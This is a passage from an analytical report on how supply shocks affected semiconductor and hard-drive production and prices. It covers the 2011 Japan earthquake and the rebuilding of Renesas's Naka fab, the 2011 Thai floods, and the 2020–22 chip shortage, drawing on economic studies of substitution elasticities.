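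The earthquake also shut Shin-Etsu Chemical's Shirakawa plant, which had 20% of world capacity for silicon wafers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw* (2011). Digitimes put its share at 22%. A third plant, owned by Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, made BT resin, which goes into the thin boards that chips sit on inside their packages. The company made around half of the world's supply, according to Electronics News' *Mitsubishi's production of vital electronic chip epoxy resin to resume*.

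| | Naka (car microcontrollers) | Shirakawa (wafers) | Mitsubishi Gas Chemical (BT resin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world supply | 20% | 20–22% | About 50% |
| Stock in hand | Enough for about 70% of orders due by the end of May | One to two months at memory-chip makers | No reliable figure |
| Plan after the earthquake | Restart on 1 September | Full output by late June or July | A quarter of output in early April, full capability from early May |
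| Outcome | Restart on 1 June, first shipments in August | Partial restart on 20 April | Recovery faster than expected |

The earthquake stopped Shin-Etsu's Shirakawa plant and a plant owned by MEMC, which together accounted for 25% of world wafer supply, according to Cuya (2011). A shared stock equal to one to two months' use would have covered that loss for four to eight months. Shirakawa was partly running again after 40 days, according to CHEManager's *Shin-Etsu Aims To Lift Output At Quake-Hit Plant By Late June* (2011), and MEMC expected full production of large wafers by mid-May, according to Solar Power Management's *MEMC resumes wafer production in Japan*. Shin-Etsu also shipped wafers from stock and turned to its other plants, as Evertiq (2011) reported.

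A chipmaker that bought all its wafers from Shirakawa had much less time, perhaps until mid-April or mid-May. The Taiwanese memory maker Powerchip was reportedly considering a different type of wafer in case the disruption continued. Digitimes reported that contract prices for memory rose in the second half of March. As in 1993, prices rose while most buyers still had material.

The resin stoppage was short enough that it needn't have caused a shortage either. If MGC kept to the restart plan in Evertiq's *MGC starts full production of BT materials in May*, the world lost about three weeks' worth of resin in total, and any stock larger than that would have covered the gap if buyers had shared it. Lee and Shen's *Major BT resin producers recovering from Japan earthquake, say IC substrate makers* reported that the main producers were ahead of expectations. The resin plant made half of the world's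 supply and Naka only a fifth of its product's, but the resin plant probably mattered less because Naka stayed shut for much longer.

### How customers helped rebuild Naka

The earthquake stopped eight Renesas plants. Two weeks later, seven were restarting and only Naka remained closed because of damage, according to Renesas. Walls and ceilings there had collapsed, hundreds of precision machines were partly or completely wrecked, and the clean rooms were no longer clean, so people could walk through them in street shoes.

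On 21 March Renesas expected to resume mass production on 1 September. Chips take about two months to make, so customers would have waited almost eight months for new ones. A week later Renesas aimed to restart part of the plant in July, and it later moved that target to mid-June. Production resumed on 1 June.

Outside help explains much of the difference. At the peak, Matsuo writes, carmakers, electronics firms, equipment makers and builders were sending more than 2,500 people a day to Naka, and work went on around the clock, seven days a week. Managers ran many repair jobs in parallel and looked for ways to speed up each one. Workers slept in on-site dormitories, at times without running water, and had the fab's equipment back in place within 20 days, according to Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery*.

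The Truth About Cars' *Inside The Industry* (2013) reports that Toyota had 659 suppliers in serious trouble and that Renesas was the worst case. It draws on the account of the man who led Toyota's part in the rebuilding. The article calls the July estimate too optimistic, but the plant beat it by a month. The estimate was presumably too optimistic only if Renesas had to rebuild with no more help than it had in March.

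The three months usually quoted for Naka's recovery cover only the time until the factory restarted. Renesas began shipping some chips from the rebuilt lines on 1 August, nearly five months after the earthquake. According to Power Systems Design, the company expected its shipping capacity, including that of other factories, to return to its earlier level at the end of September, a month sooner than it had previously thought.

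Renesas had been moving some of Naka's products to those factories since the spring. In June its other plants and outside contractors supplied 10% of Naka's former capacity, and the company expected them to supply 50% by October. GlobalFoundries, one of the contractors, got the work because it had taken over an old fab from Hitachi, one of Renesas's parent companies, and some Renesas engineers knew it. Where Renesas had no direct replacement for a chip, it sometimes offered customers a similar one with extra functions.

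Toyota was building cars at close to its old rate before Naka's rebuilt lines had shipped any chips. Its output in Japan was 78% lower in April than a year earlier, but only 16% lower in June and 12% higher in August. Existing chip stocks must have helped, since Renesas told customers that finished and half-finished goods would cover about 70% of the orders due by the end of May, according to Evertiq. Those stocks also mean that a chip shortage can't explain most of the April drop. Toyota was short of 150 different parts that month, and many had nothing to do with Renesas.

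Toyota's forecast of its recovery was far too pessimistic. On 22 April it expected production to return to normal in November or December, but less than three weeks later it moved the date up to June.

Nissan's output was back to its previous year's level in May, while Honda's was still 51% below in June. Matsuo suggests that Toyota and Honda recovered more slowly because their suppliers all bought certain microcontrollers from Naka. According to SEMI's *Automotive chip manufacturing in Japan drives innovation*, Renesas had about 40% of the market before the earthquake and lost share to other chipmakers afterwards. It remained the largest microcontroller maker until 2015, when two rivals merged and overtook it.

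Naka's neighbours, customers and equipment suppliers all wanted the fab running again and were free to help. Export controls that cover chipmaking tools as well as chips are meant to block some of this help. A targeted country can still send thousands of its own engineers to a struggling fab, but it can't count on getting engineers from foreign equipment makers.

### Why there was no second source

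Toyota had tried to avoid depending on one supplier. It reduced the share of its electronic control systems that it bought from Denso from 74% in 1992 to 44% by 2007. After the earthquake, it discovered that Denso and Denso's competitors all bought the same microcontrollers from Naka. Toyota generally knew its suppliers' suppliers, but not the firms beyond them, and it needed a week to list 500 parts that would be hard to get.

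Matsuo argues that Denso must have known about the risk, but a second source would have been expensive. Car chips have to survive heat, cold and vibration for up to 20 years, with about one defect per million, compared with about 200 for consumer chips. Buyers also write software for a particular microcontroller. Another maker's chip may run the same instructions but respond at a slightly different speed, and engineers then have to retune the whole system to keep the car safe.

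Customers also certify the production line, so Renesas couldn't freely change its machines or processes while rebuilding. Matsuo cites a critic who thought this might have prolonged the recovery. Given a year or two, Denso could overcome these obstacles by writing a second set of software and certifying another fab, but it could do little of that in the first few months.

### Fabs that only lost power

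Most fabs recover from earthquakes much faster than Naka did. The September 1999 earthquake in central Taiwan cut power to Hsinchu, where most of the island's fabs were. Their buildings largely withstood the shaking, and undamaged fabs resumed work within days of power returning. In April 2024, after Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years, the chipmaker TSMC announced that it had recovered more than 70% of its fab equipment within ten hours.

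Better preparation can explain part of the improvement. After 2011, Renesas strengthened its buildings and set a target of recovering from an equally strong earthquake within one month. It also urged customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months of stock. When another earthquake shook Naka in February 2021, the plant returned to full capacity in about a week, SemiMedia reported. After one in March 2022, Renesas again aimed to recover within a week but ran slightly late, according to its *Impact of the March 16 Earthquake in the Coast of Fukushima Prefecture* (2022). Both earthquakes were much weaker than the one in 2011, so these recoveries don't show that the one-month target was realistic. The work also did not protect Naka from other accidents, such as the fire that stopped production there in March 2021.

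How long a fab stays shut depends mostly on whether the accident wrecked its clean rooms and machines or only interrupted their operation. The strength of the earthquake and the plant's share of world supply predict the length of a shutdown much less well.

### Output fell in step with imports

The shortage also reached factories in the United States. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) measured its effects by comparing the US affiliates of Japanese multinationals with other multinationals operating there, weighted to have a similar mix of sizes and industries. Inputs from Japan made up 22% of the Japanese affiliates' costs and only 1% of the others'. If both groups faced the same US demand and only the Japanese affiliates lost parts, the difference between the groups should measure the effect of the missing parts.

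The economists linked confidential US Census Bureau records of individual import and export shipments to directories of who owned each firm. They separated parts and materials from finished goods and added up each firm's trade by month. The Census Bureau had no monthly figures for output, so the economists used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in, assuming that firms export a steady share of what they make.

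Relative to the comparison group, the Japanese affiliates' imports of inputs fell to about half their usual level by June 2011. Their estimated output was 53% below trend in May. Output fell almost immediately and, over the whole period, roughly one-for-one with imports. The affiliates held just over three weeks of materials on average, so stocks offered little protection.

Exports are an imperfect measure of output, but a separate check on car plants found a similar pattern. Production at Japanese-owned plants in North America was 59% below trend in May and recovered by September. Rival carmakers don't appear to have raised production to take advantage, perhaps because they had little time or spare capacity.

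The fall in output was large given that imported inputs from all countries made up only 35% of the affiliates' costs. If those inputs had been moderately easy to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of one, halving them would have reduced output by about 22% with all other inputs unchanged. Output actually fell by more than twice as much.

Economists call a one-for-one fall like this a Leontief relationship, after the economist Wassily Leontief. Production works like a recipe with fixed proportions, so a baker with half the eggs can make half the cakes, however much flour is left. The study represents this and less extreme cases with one formula:

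output = [(1 − μ) × (D / (1 − μ))^r + μ × (M / μ)^r]^(1/r), where r = (ψ − 1) / ψ

D is the quantity of domestic inputs, M is the quantity of imported inputs, μ is the weight of imports in production and ψ is the elasticity of substitution. As ψ approaches zero, the formula becomes min(D / (1 − μ), M / μ), which is the extreme case from the first section with weights added.

A one-for-one fall doesn't prove that ψ is near zero, because a firm that could freely shed workers and cancel other orders might shrink everything in proportion. But Boehm and colleagues found no significant change in employment or pay at the Japanese affiliates, and Japanese carmakers said they would use the stoppages for training instead of laying people off. The firms had workers and machines that they couldn't use without the parts.

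To estimate the elasticities, the economists used the six months before the earthquake to infer each firm's productivity and preferred mix of inputs. They then looked for the elasticities that best explained each firm's output from April to September 2011, given its inputs. The estimates therefore cover six months. This table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Firms in the United States | Number | Japanese and other materials | All materials and capital or labour |
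|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese affiliates | 105 | 0.20 (0.02–0.43) | 0.03 (0.03–0.67) |
| Other multinationals | 304 | 0.62 (0.16–0.69) | 0.04 (0.04–0.51) |
| Non-multinationals | 141 | 0.42 (0.26–0.58) | 0.03 (0.03–1.68) |

The elasticity of 0.03 is uncertain. Its interval extends to 0.67 for the Japanese affiliates, and the estimate rises to 0.24 when larger firms get more weight. The estimate of 0.20 is more reliable, and the car industry's problems don't fully explain it, since the estimate for affiliates in other industries was 0.09.

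The economists think the main reason is that the Japanese affiliates bought 86% of their imported inputs from related companies, often as specialised parts that nobody else made. This can't be the only reason, because non-multinationals bought almost nothing this way and still had an elasticity of only 0.42. These figures cover all kinds of inputs. A certified microcontroller is probably harder to replace than the average input, while a standard memory chip may be easier.

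### How the shock spread through Japan

A firm can also suffer when its supplier's supplier stops production, even if it doesn't know that supplier exists. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced these effects using a Japanese credit agency's records of who bought from whom among about 750,000 firms, nearly 21,000 of them in the disaster area. They compared the sales of firms with direct or indirect links to that area with those of firms at least five links away, and left out the four worst-hit prefectures so that local damage wouldn't distort the results.

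| Link to firms in the disaster area | Change in sales growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| Customer | −3.8 percentage points |
| Customer's customer | −2.8 |
| Supplier | −3.1 |
| Supplier's supplier | −2.1 |

The losses shrank with distance along the supply chain but were still measurable four links away. Power cuts don't explain the losses, because firms showed a similar pattern in western Japan, where a separate grid lost almost no power. When the economists replaced the real links with random ones, the effect largely disappeared. Some firms may have owned plants inside the disaster area, which would exaggerate the spread. The estimates for customers and suppliers fell to 2.3 points among firms with a single plant.

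Carvalho and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's growth in gross domestic product (GDP) by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. They estimated that the loss would have been 0.21 points without links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. Supply chains therefore more than doubled the damage, but the total was still modest for a disaster of this size.

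Much of the gap between the 53% fall in output and the 3.8-point loss of sales growth comes from what the studies measured. The 53% is for the worst month at firms that relied heavily on Japan. The 3.8-point figure is an average over a year, by the end of which production had largely recovered, and it includes firms that bought very little from the disaster area.

Firms also had time to find other partners. In an early version of their study, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with trading partners in the affected areas tended to form new business relationships. In the published version, they estimate that the elasticity of substitution between different intermediate inputs is 1.18 over a year. With an elasticity above one, a firm that loses an input completely can still produce something, although at 1.18 it wouldn't produce much.

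The 1.18 is an average that treats every input as equally replaceable. Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026), in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, used a simulation of the global car industry to test how much such assumptions matter. They first let a failed supplier's customers turn to any firm that shared at least one product with it, which can easily overstate how many suppliers could step in. They then allowed only firms that made something similar to the missing part. The second rule made failures four to five times larger, though the factor ranged from 1.2 to 18 under other assumptions.

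### Why six months can't stand for six years

Boehm and colleagues warn that any elasticity estimate is specific to the period and kind of shock it comes from. In 2011, as after the 1993 resin plant explosion, replacing a supplier that would resume production within months was rarely worthwhile.

Carvalho and colleagues compare their result with a study by Peter and Ruane of Indian manufacturing plants, which found elasticities of 4.7 to 8 between broad types of materials over seven years. The next table uses the formula above to show how much these differences matter, assuming that the missing input normally accounts for 20% of costs and that the firm uses the same amount of every other input.

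| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Output lost if supply halves | Output lost if supply falls 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strict Leontief case | 50% | 90% |
| 0.20 | Japanese affiliates in the US, six months | 29% | 85% |
| 1.18 | Firms in Japan, one year | 12% | 33% |
| 4.7 | Plants in India, seven years | 11% | 21% |

Applying the six-month figure to the seventh year of a 90% cut would predict a loss four times as large as the long-run figure implies. Not all of that difference is due to time, since the studies cover different countries and define inputs differently. But replacement supply also grew over time within a single company. For the Naka plant, it was 10% of the plant's old capacity in June and was expected to reach 50% in October.

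The long-run figures could also overstate how easily a firm under export controls can find substitutes. Indian manufacturers could usually buy from the supplier with the best substitute, whereas a government that restricts exports of advanced chips tries to block the closest substitutes too. The firm's elasticity of substitution should still rise over the years, but how far depends on what domestic suppliers learn to make.

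## The 2011 Thai floods and hard drive prices

The floods that hit Thailand's hard drive factories in late 2011 left the best record of whether a technology's price trend returns after a supply shock. This report includes them for that reason, although hard drives store data on spinning magnetic disks rather than chips. The studies of the Tohoku earthquake measured lost output, which mostly recovered within months, but they did not measure whether lost progress is recovered too.

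Drive shipments recovered in about a year, but the price of storage took two years to return to its old level, and since then it has fallen more slowly than before the flood. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern Branwen takes this as evidence that technical progress is fragile. He is probably right that drive makers never made up the lost two years. The flood is much less likely to have caused the slower progress afterwards, because drive technology seems to have been slowing already.

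### What the water stopped

Thailand made around half of the world's hard drives, according to CDRinfo's *Western Digital Resumes Hard Drive Production in Thailand*. Western Digital, then the largest maker, built about 60% of its drives there. Its factory at Bang Pa-in was under six feet of water from 15 October. Western Digital's *WD Updates December Quarter Outlook, Reports on Recovery Effort in Thailand* (2011) reports that pumps had cleared the site by 17 November, mains power returned on 26 November and production restarted on 30 November, a week ahead of schedule. The company's other Thai drive site, Navanakorn, was still under two feet of water.

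Early in 2012, TWICE reported that Western Digital had resumed production in Thailand of sliders, the tiny parts that hold a drive's read and write heads. The company expected to regain full capacity by the third quarter.

Western Digital estimated that the industry could ship about 120 million drives in the last quarter of 2011, including existing stock, while customers wanted 170–180 million. World shipments fell by 29%, according to figures from the research firm IHS iSuppli in *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (Eddy, 2012).

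Western Digital's plants explain only part of that. The company had shipped 52.2 million drives in the same quarter a year earlier, so its Thai plants probably supplied a little under a fifth of world demand. Toshiba also had a flooded plant. Seagate's factories stayed dry, but it still expected to ship 16% fewer drives than in the previous quarter. A likely reason is that assembly plants elsewhere used Thai parts. Enterprise Storage Forum's *Thailand Floods Continue to Impact Storage Market* raised this possibility at the time.

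There is no good figure for stocks, but shops can't have held much. *The flood that caused a drought* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Talavera and Vu, 2023) used monthly listings from a US price comparison site to count how many sellers had each drive available. Listings for Western Digital drives fell by 44% within a month and hadn't recovered nine months after the flood. Listings for other makers' drives fell by less. A listing shows only that a seller has some stock, so the number of drives on sale may have fallen by more or less than the number of listings.

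The same study found little change in the price of flash drives, which store data on memory chips and were the closest substitute. Flash was still much more expensive, so few buyers seem to have switched.

Forecasts of the factories' recovery were fairly accurate. In June 2012 IHS expected production to recover fully by the third quarter, and volumes did recover in September. IHS then forecast shipments of 524 million drives for 2012, up from 502.5 million in 2011, according to CRN's *IHS iSuppli*.

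Western Digital lost first place in shipments to Seagate in the flood quarter but regained it by the second quarter of 2012, according to IHS figures that TechPowerUp published. By then it had bought Hitachi's drive business, which must have helped.

### Prices took twice as long

The best price record comes from Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk. It paid $0.044 per gigabyte in September 2011 and didn't get that price again until September 2013, according to Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives*. In between, it paid as much as $0.064. When the crisis began, industry commentators expected the market to recover in three months to a year.

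Individual prices rose much further. The three-terabyte drive that Backblaze usually bought went from about $130 in September to $249 in November, and its buyer once saw a price of $349. The company avoided some of the increase by switching to other makers and by buying external drives and removing them from their cases. If it had kept buying its usual drives, it would have spent $1.14 million more over two years than its earlier price trend implied. It spent about $530,000 more instead, so the substitutes saved it over half of the extra cost.

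Drives were scarce for only part of those two years. IHS blamed the slow fall in prices partly on long-term contracts that locked in PC makers, and partly on mergers that had left two dominant drive makers. Western Digital lost the most production, but it earned more on each drive it could still sell. It expected its gross margin in the flood quarter, before flood-related charges, to exceed its usual range of 18–23%.

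### A delayed trend and a slower trend

A price that has returned to its pre-flood level is still higher than it would have been without the flood, because it would have kept falling. Suppose a price of 100 normally halves every two years, but an accident stops it from falling for the first two. The table shows what might happen next.

| | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Delay at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
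| No accident | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 3.1 | None |
| Catches up by year 4 | 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 3.1 | None |
| Old rate resumes | 100 | 50 | 25 | 6.3 | 2 years |
| Halves only every four years | 100 | 71 | 50 | 25 | 6 years |

The delay stays at two years if progress returns to its old rate, but keeps growing if progress remains slower. Similarly, a chip control might set its targets' capabilities back once or slow their improvement every year, and it could take several years of data to tell which.

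### Branwen's predictions

Branwen took Kryder's law, a rule of thumb about hard drives, to mean that prices halve every year. He had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 in March 2011, so he would have expected three terabytes to cost about $50 a year later. In March 2012, the cheapest three-terabyte drive cost $200. He estimated that the flood had set prices back by two years, since one halving hadn't happened and an earlier one had been reversed.

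By August 2012 a three-terabyte drive cost $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar. Starting from that price, Branwen made four dated predictions, assuming that prices would again halve every year but wouldn't catch up with the earlier trend. The last column of the table shows what he would have predicted if he had assumed a slower decline of 29% a year, the rate at which Backblaze's costs fell before the flood.

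| Gigabytes per dollar | Branwen's prediction | Actual | At 29% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 | 24.4 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23.3 | 28.2 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30 | 34.5 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 | 39.8 |

All four predictions were too optimistic, the last by more than a factor of two. Branwen concluded that he had, if anything, underestimated the slowdown.

But most of the error came from assuming that prices would halve every year. Backblaze cites figures showing that a gigabyte cost over $1 million in 1981 and less than $0.05 in 2011, so the price halved about every 15 months on average. The company's own cost per gigabyte fell from $0.11 in January 2009 to $0.044 in September 2011, a rate of halving about every two years. The actual figures are only 9–18% below the predictions in the last column.

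Branwen's claim that there was no catch-up still holds after this correction. If Backblaze's cost had kept falling at the pre-flood rate, it would have been about $0.022 per gigabyte by September 2013, half of what the company actually paid. Prices would have had to fall faster than before the flood to catch up, but they fell more slowly. Backblaze's cost fell only about 12% a year from September 2013 to November 2022, when it reached $0.014.

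### Mergers, flash memory and technical limits

No study appears to separate the flood's effect on hard drive prices from the effects of other changes in the industry. Mergers are another plausible cause of higher prices, because they reduced the number of drive makers from five to three. Western Digital agreed to buy Hitachi's drive business in March 2011, and Seagate agreed to buy Samsung's in April, months before the flood. Both deals were completed within about five months of it.

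Nakata, Sawada and Sekiguchi (2016), in *Market Concentration and Risk-Prevention Incentives*, come closest to testing rival causes. They found that after the flood the average price of a drive and the makers' margins stayed high, while shipments settled slightly below their old level. Higher demand would have raised both prices and shipments, so the economists argue that the flood triggered a de facto cartel, though they don't claim to have proved it. They use a standard model of a market with a few similar producers:

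price − cost = (α − c) / (n + 1)

quantity = [n / (n + 1)] × (α − c) / β

Here n is the number of makers, c is the cost of making a drive, α is the lowest price at which nobody would buy one, and β is how much the price falls with each extra drive on the market.

A simpler explanation is that the mergers left fewer competitors. In the same model, going from five makers to three raises the markup by half and reduces the quantity by 10%, without any collusion. A full cartel would triple the markup and reduce the quantity by 40%, but shipments fell only slightly. The mergers may not have had their full effect right away, because China's competition authority kept Western Digital from fully combining with Hitachi's business until October 2015. Average prices per drive can also rise because buyers choose bigger drives, so they aren't a good measure of what storage costs.

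Weaker competition can raise prices once, but it can slow their decline for a decade only if drive makers also innovate less. Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Mergers and innovation*, found no sign of reduced innovation. They used flash memory firms to estimate what would have happened to the drive makers without the mergers. Relative to that estimate, research spending at Seagate and Western Digital rose by about 2.5 percentage points of revenue, although some of Western Digital's increase may have been duplicated work. The price per gigabyte of new drives was 26% lower than estimated, but the margin of error is from 56% lower to 24% higher. Because the mergers and the flood happened close together, these results can't separate their effects.

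*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) studies how the hard drive industry shrank from a dozen makers to three. According to Bennato and colleagues, the paper's simulations suggest that mergers do little harm to innovation as long as three makers remain.

Demand was also moving to phones, tablets and laptops that used flash memory, but this shift probably explains the lower hard drive shipments better than it explains the slower fall in prices. Losing customers would normally lower drive prices at first. It could slow progress later by leaving drive makers with less money for research, but their research spending rose relative to revenue. Drives also kept the growing market for archives and cloud storage.

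Technical limits are the explanation that best fits the price data. Drive makers lower the cost of storage mainly by packing more data onto each disk. Growth in data density slowed sharply in about 2010, to around 11% a year, according to *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, an account of a conference on data storage. If a disk costs the same to make but holds 11% more each year, the cost per gigabyte falls by 10% a year, which is close to the 12% annual fall that Backblaze saw after 2013.

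Lauhoff and Decad (2024) of IBM found that flash and magnetic tape kept improving at their historical rates while improvement in hard drives slowed. Tape is also magnetic, but its bits are much larger, so they can shrink further. This suggests a physical limit specific to hard drives.

The slowdown in density began only about a year before the flood, and yearly figures can't date it exactly. But the flood damaged factories, and it's hard to see how losing them for a few months could have held back research for ten years. As with the memory price plateau after 1993, people probably blame an accident for a slowdown that had other causes. The flood itself most likely caused a delay of up to two years, though the mergers may account for some of that.

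Branwen partly answers this by arguing that, although contracts and mergers may well have prolonged the high prices, every industry has peculiarities like these, and outsiders can't know which ones will matter until something goes wrong. That is a reason for forecasts to allow for longer delays than the repair time alone would suggest.

### Power failures at Toshiba's memory plant

Branwen also cites two accidents that did involve chips. On 8 December 2010, a 0.07-second voltage drop at Toshiba's flash memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, was more than the plant's backup power system could handle. The plant was back in full operation after two days, but Toshiba warned that its flash shipments could fall by as much as 20% over the next two months or so. That would be up to 12 days of output.

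When a fab stops, it loses more production time than the stoppage itself because a wafer takes 8 to 12 weeks to process. A power cut often ruins the wafers inside machines at that moment, and dust can spoil others if the air filters stop. For example, a fab that has ten weeks' worth of wafers in progress and discards a fifth of them loses two weeks of output, even if the machines restart within the hour.

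*Slowing Moore's Law* treats the 20% as the actual loss, but it was Toshiba's forecast of its maximum possible loss. Dan Hutcheson, a chip-manufacturing analyst, called it a worst case. Michael Yang of iSuppli calculated that it would reduce world flash shipments by 7.5% over the two months and expected no effect on the year as a whole.

A 13-minute power cut in June 2019 did more damage. It hit a fab that Toshiba ran with Western Digital and reduced the world's flash output for the quarter by an estimated 16%, or about two weeks of supply. Neither accident seems to have affected the long-term trend. The amount of data that flash makers fit into a given area has grown by a steady 30% a year since about 2010.

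## The 2020–22 chip shortage

In most of the earlier cases, some producers had spare capacity, but the two fires in Japan and the freeze in Texas between October 2020 and March 2021 stopped fabs when nearly all the others were full. The stoppages worsened a worldwide shortage that kept carmakers from building about 12 million vehicles in two years. The shortage ended mainly because demand fell, and much of the new capacity companies ordered in response came too late to help.

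The shortage began with a surge in demand, so only the fires and the freeze were, strictly speaking, supply shocks. They happened when chips were already scarce, which makes them a good test of how an accident affects buyers who have almost no stock and no other supplier.

### How buyers ran short

When the pandemic began, carmakers expected a slump, shut their factories and cancelled orders with foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. Stokes (2021) reports in *Chip Crisis!* that foundries such as TSMC then gave the capacity to makers of phones and laptops, which expected to sell more. Demand for cars recovered sooner than carmakers had predicted, and the foundries had no room for their large new orders. The Chinese company Huawei had also begun stockpiling chips in response to sanctions, so earlier trade restrictions probably made the shortage somewhat worse for everyone else.

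Fabs couldn't produce much more. In late 2021, the US Department of Commerce surveyed more than 150 chipmakers and chip users. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that fabs ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. Going from 90% to full capacity would raise output by only 11%. Median demand for the chips that buyers singled out was as much as 17% higher than in 2019.

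Rising demand alone can open a gap like this, even if no plant fails. If a buyer needs 17% more chips and its supply stays level, it gets about 15% fewer than it needs. An export control could create the same kind of gap for a Chinese AI developer just by stopping its supply from growing.

### Waiting times and stocks

Analysts tracked the shortage through lead times, the gap between ordering a chip and receiving it. The usual source for these figures is the research firm Susquehanna Financial Group. The table collects Susquehanna's average lead times from fDi Intelligence, Bloomberg's *Chip Lead Times Stretch to 16 Weeks Indicating More Supply Angst* (2021), Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor Chip Delivery Times Extend to Record 20 Weeks*, SemiMedia's *SFG* (2021), Taipei Times (2022) and BNN Bloomberg.

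| Quarter | Month | Weeks, old method | Weeks, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2020 | May | – | 13.6 |
| First, 2021 | March | 16 | – |
| Second or third, 2021 | Mid-year | 20.2 | – |
| Fourth, 2021 | November | 22.3 | About 24.9 |
| Fourth, 2021 | December | – | 25.8 |
| Second, 2022 | May | – | 27.1 |

Susquehanna added data sources at the end of 2021, which raised its November figure by about two and a half weeks. Joining the old and new series would therefore overstate December's increase in the wait, which was six days. The May 2020 figure presumably comes from the new series, since fDi Intelligence compares it directly with the peak.

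Some buyers waited far longer than the average. Lead times for microcontrollers were 26.5 weeks in mid-2021, and Apogee, a Californian maker of recording equipment, told Stokes that it was facing waits of over 60 weeks. But lead times can exaggerate a shortage, because buyers who expect a long wait order early and order too much, which lengthens the queue even if nobody is using more chips. Analysts were already worried about this in April 2021, according to Bloomberg.

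Buyers' inventories are a better guide to how exposed they were. In the Commerce Department's survey, the median inventory of the chips that were hardest to get fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to under five days' in 2021. Inventories of other chips may have fallen less.

Suppose an accident removes a fifth of the supply of some chip and nobody can replace the lost supply. The formula for time to survive gives 200 days for a 40-day stock and 25 days for a five-day stock. Many damaged fabs can recover within 200 days but very few within 25, so the same accident could be harmless at 2019 stock levels and stop factories at 2021 levels.

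### Vehicles not built

S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023) estimates that the shortage reduced car production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, including 3.5 million in the third quarter. It estimates further losses of 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. The 2021 loss equals about 11% of the vehicles built in 2019. AutoForecast Solutions put the losses at 10.5 million in 2021 and nearly 4.4 million in 2022, according to Emkay's *Microchip Shortage* (2023).

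S&P Global Mobility compared carmakers' announcements with its own estimate of what they had planned to build. The resulting estimate of lost production is too high if the plans were too ambitious, or if carmakers blamed chips for other problems. The Truth About Cars' *Chip Shortage Lambasts Europe, Supply Chains Confront New Problems* (2022) suggests that carmakers did use chips as a catch-all excuse for supply problems.

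S&P Global Mobility also says the car industry has lost roughly a decade of growth. In early 2019 the company expected annual production to pass 100 million vehicles as soon as 2022, but by 2023 it didn't expect this until after 2030. The chip shortage shouldn't be blamed for most of that delay, because production had already fallen from 94.1 million in 2018 to about 88 million in 2019, before the pandemic, and the company lists the shortage as one of several causes.

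### The Naka fire and its recovery curve

On 19 March 2021, a plating machine caught fire at Renesas's Naka factory, the same one that the 2011 earthquake had wrecked. In about five and a half hours, the fire burned 11 machines, about 2% of those in the building, and 5% of one clean-room floor. But soot had spread, and production ran across both that floor and the undamaged one above, so the whole line stopped.

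Renesas had almost a third of the world market for car microcontrollers, according to Stokes. Argus Media's *Chip plant closure pressures Japanese car output* reports that about two-thirds of the burnt line served carmakers. There's no good figure for the line's share of world supply.

Renesas published its forecasts throughout the recovery, which makes this the best-documented recovery of the period. The table draws on its *UPDATE 3* (2021) and three later notices, *UPDATE 4*, *UPDATE 6* and *UPDATE 10*. The end-of-May figures come from another Renesas notice.

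| Date | Days after the fire | Capacity | Renesas's forecast at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 2 | 0% | Restart within a month |
| 30 March | 11 | 0% | Normal shipments about 100 days after the fire, or late June |
| 17 April | 29 | Just under 10% | Full capacity by the end of May, normal shipments in early July |
| 31 May | 73 | 88% | Full capacity by mid-June |
| 24 June | 97 | 100% | Normal shipments around the third week of July |

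Renesas met its first target by restarting within a month. It reached full capacity more than three weeks later than planned and pushed back its forecast for normal shipments by about as much. These delays fit Simchi-Levi and colleagues' warning about optimistic suppliers, though the error was small.

It was smaller still measured in chips. If capacity rose linearly between the dates in the table, the production line lost about 53 days of output. Reaching full capacity by the end of May would have saved only about four of those days, because most of the line was running by then. In March, Renesas had based its estimate of the financial damage on a loss of one and a half to two months' output, and 53 days is in the middle of that range.

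Finished stock offered Renesas little protection. The company had about ¥2 billion of it, enough to cover about five days of lost sales at ¥13 billion a month. However, three-quarters of its unfinished wafers had survived.

In principle, other factories could make about two-thirds of the line's products. Renesas first warned that these factories were too busy to take all the work immediately, but it later found more capacity than it had expected. By April it estimated that it could replace 98% of two months' output of the products suitable for outsourcing, up from its March estimate of just over 90%. Evertiq's *Renesas to shift production from fire-hit Naka fab* reported that another Renesas plant, in western Japan, would also take some of the work.

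Renesas needed new machines to repair the line. The fire had damaged 23, and by mid-April the company had confirmed that 17 replacements would arrive that month. The last machine it needed, which polishes wafers, came on 27 May, and the line couldn't reach full capacity until that machine was working. Equipment makers and customers helped, as they had in 2011, but a fab under export controls can't count on that help.

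### The fire at Asahi Kasei Microdevices

Five months earlier, on 20 October 2020, a fire started in a clean room at Asahi Kasei Microdevices' plant in Nobeoka, southern Japan. It burned for 64 hours. Asahi Kasei's *Process Safety* explains that the room's air filters kept removing the smoke, so the fire had time to grow before the detector went off. Firefighters then had trouble entering the almost completely sealed space.

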